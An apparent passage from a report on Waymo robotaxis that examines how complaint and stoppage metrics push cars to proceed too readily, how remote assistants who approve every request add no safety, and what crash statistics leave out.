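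Complaints also discourage stopping, because a needless stop is easy to see. California defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help, and Waymo reports these to the state. If a car crosses an intersection when it should have asked, and hits nothing, the mistake isn't included in that count, and passengers may not notice it. A company that responds mainly to complaints and stoppage counts will therefore tend to make its cars proceed too readily, until a crash or a video shows the mistake. Regulators can then punish the company severely, as the freeway ban shows.

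Frequent questions can also wear down the people who answer them. Suppose a car asks for confirmation at 100 intersections, 95 of which are safe to cross. An assistant who always says yes will answer quickly and be right 95% of the time, but will approve all five unsafe crossings. The car would be no safer than one that never asked. The inattentive operator in Tempe shows a similar danger, although she was watching a car rather than answering its questions. There is no public evidence on whether Waymo's assistants approve requests too readily. A company could find out by mixing recorded cases where the right answer is no into the assistants' usual requests and checking how many they reject.

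### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. Suppressing stops in general could worsen that record, since some stops presumably prevent crashes.

But crash rates leave out some of the harm in this section, such as a 40-minute ambulance delay or a drive through a construction zone that happens not to hit anyone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A city deciding how many robotaxis to allow would need to know how often both robotaxis and human drivers block streets and enter lanes they shouldn't, as well as how often they crash.
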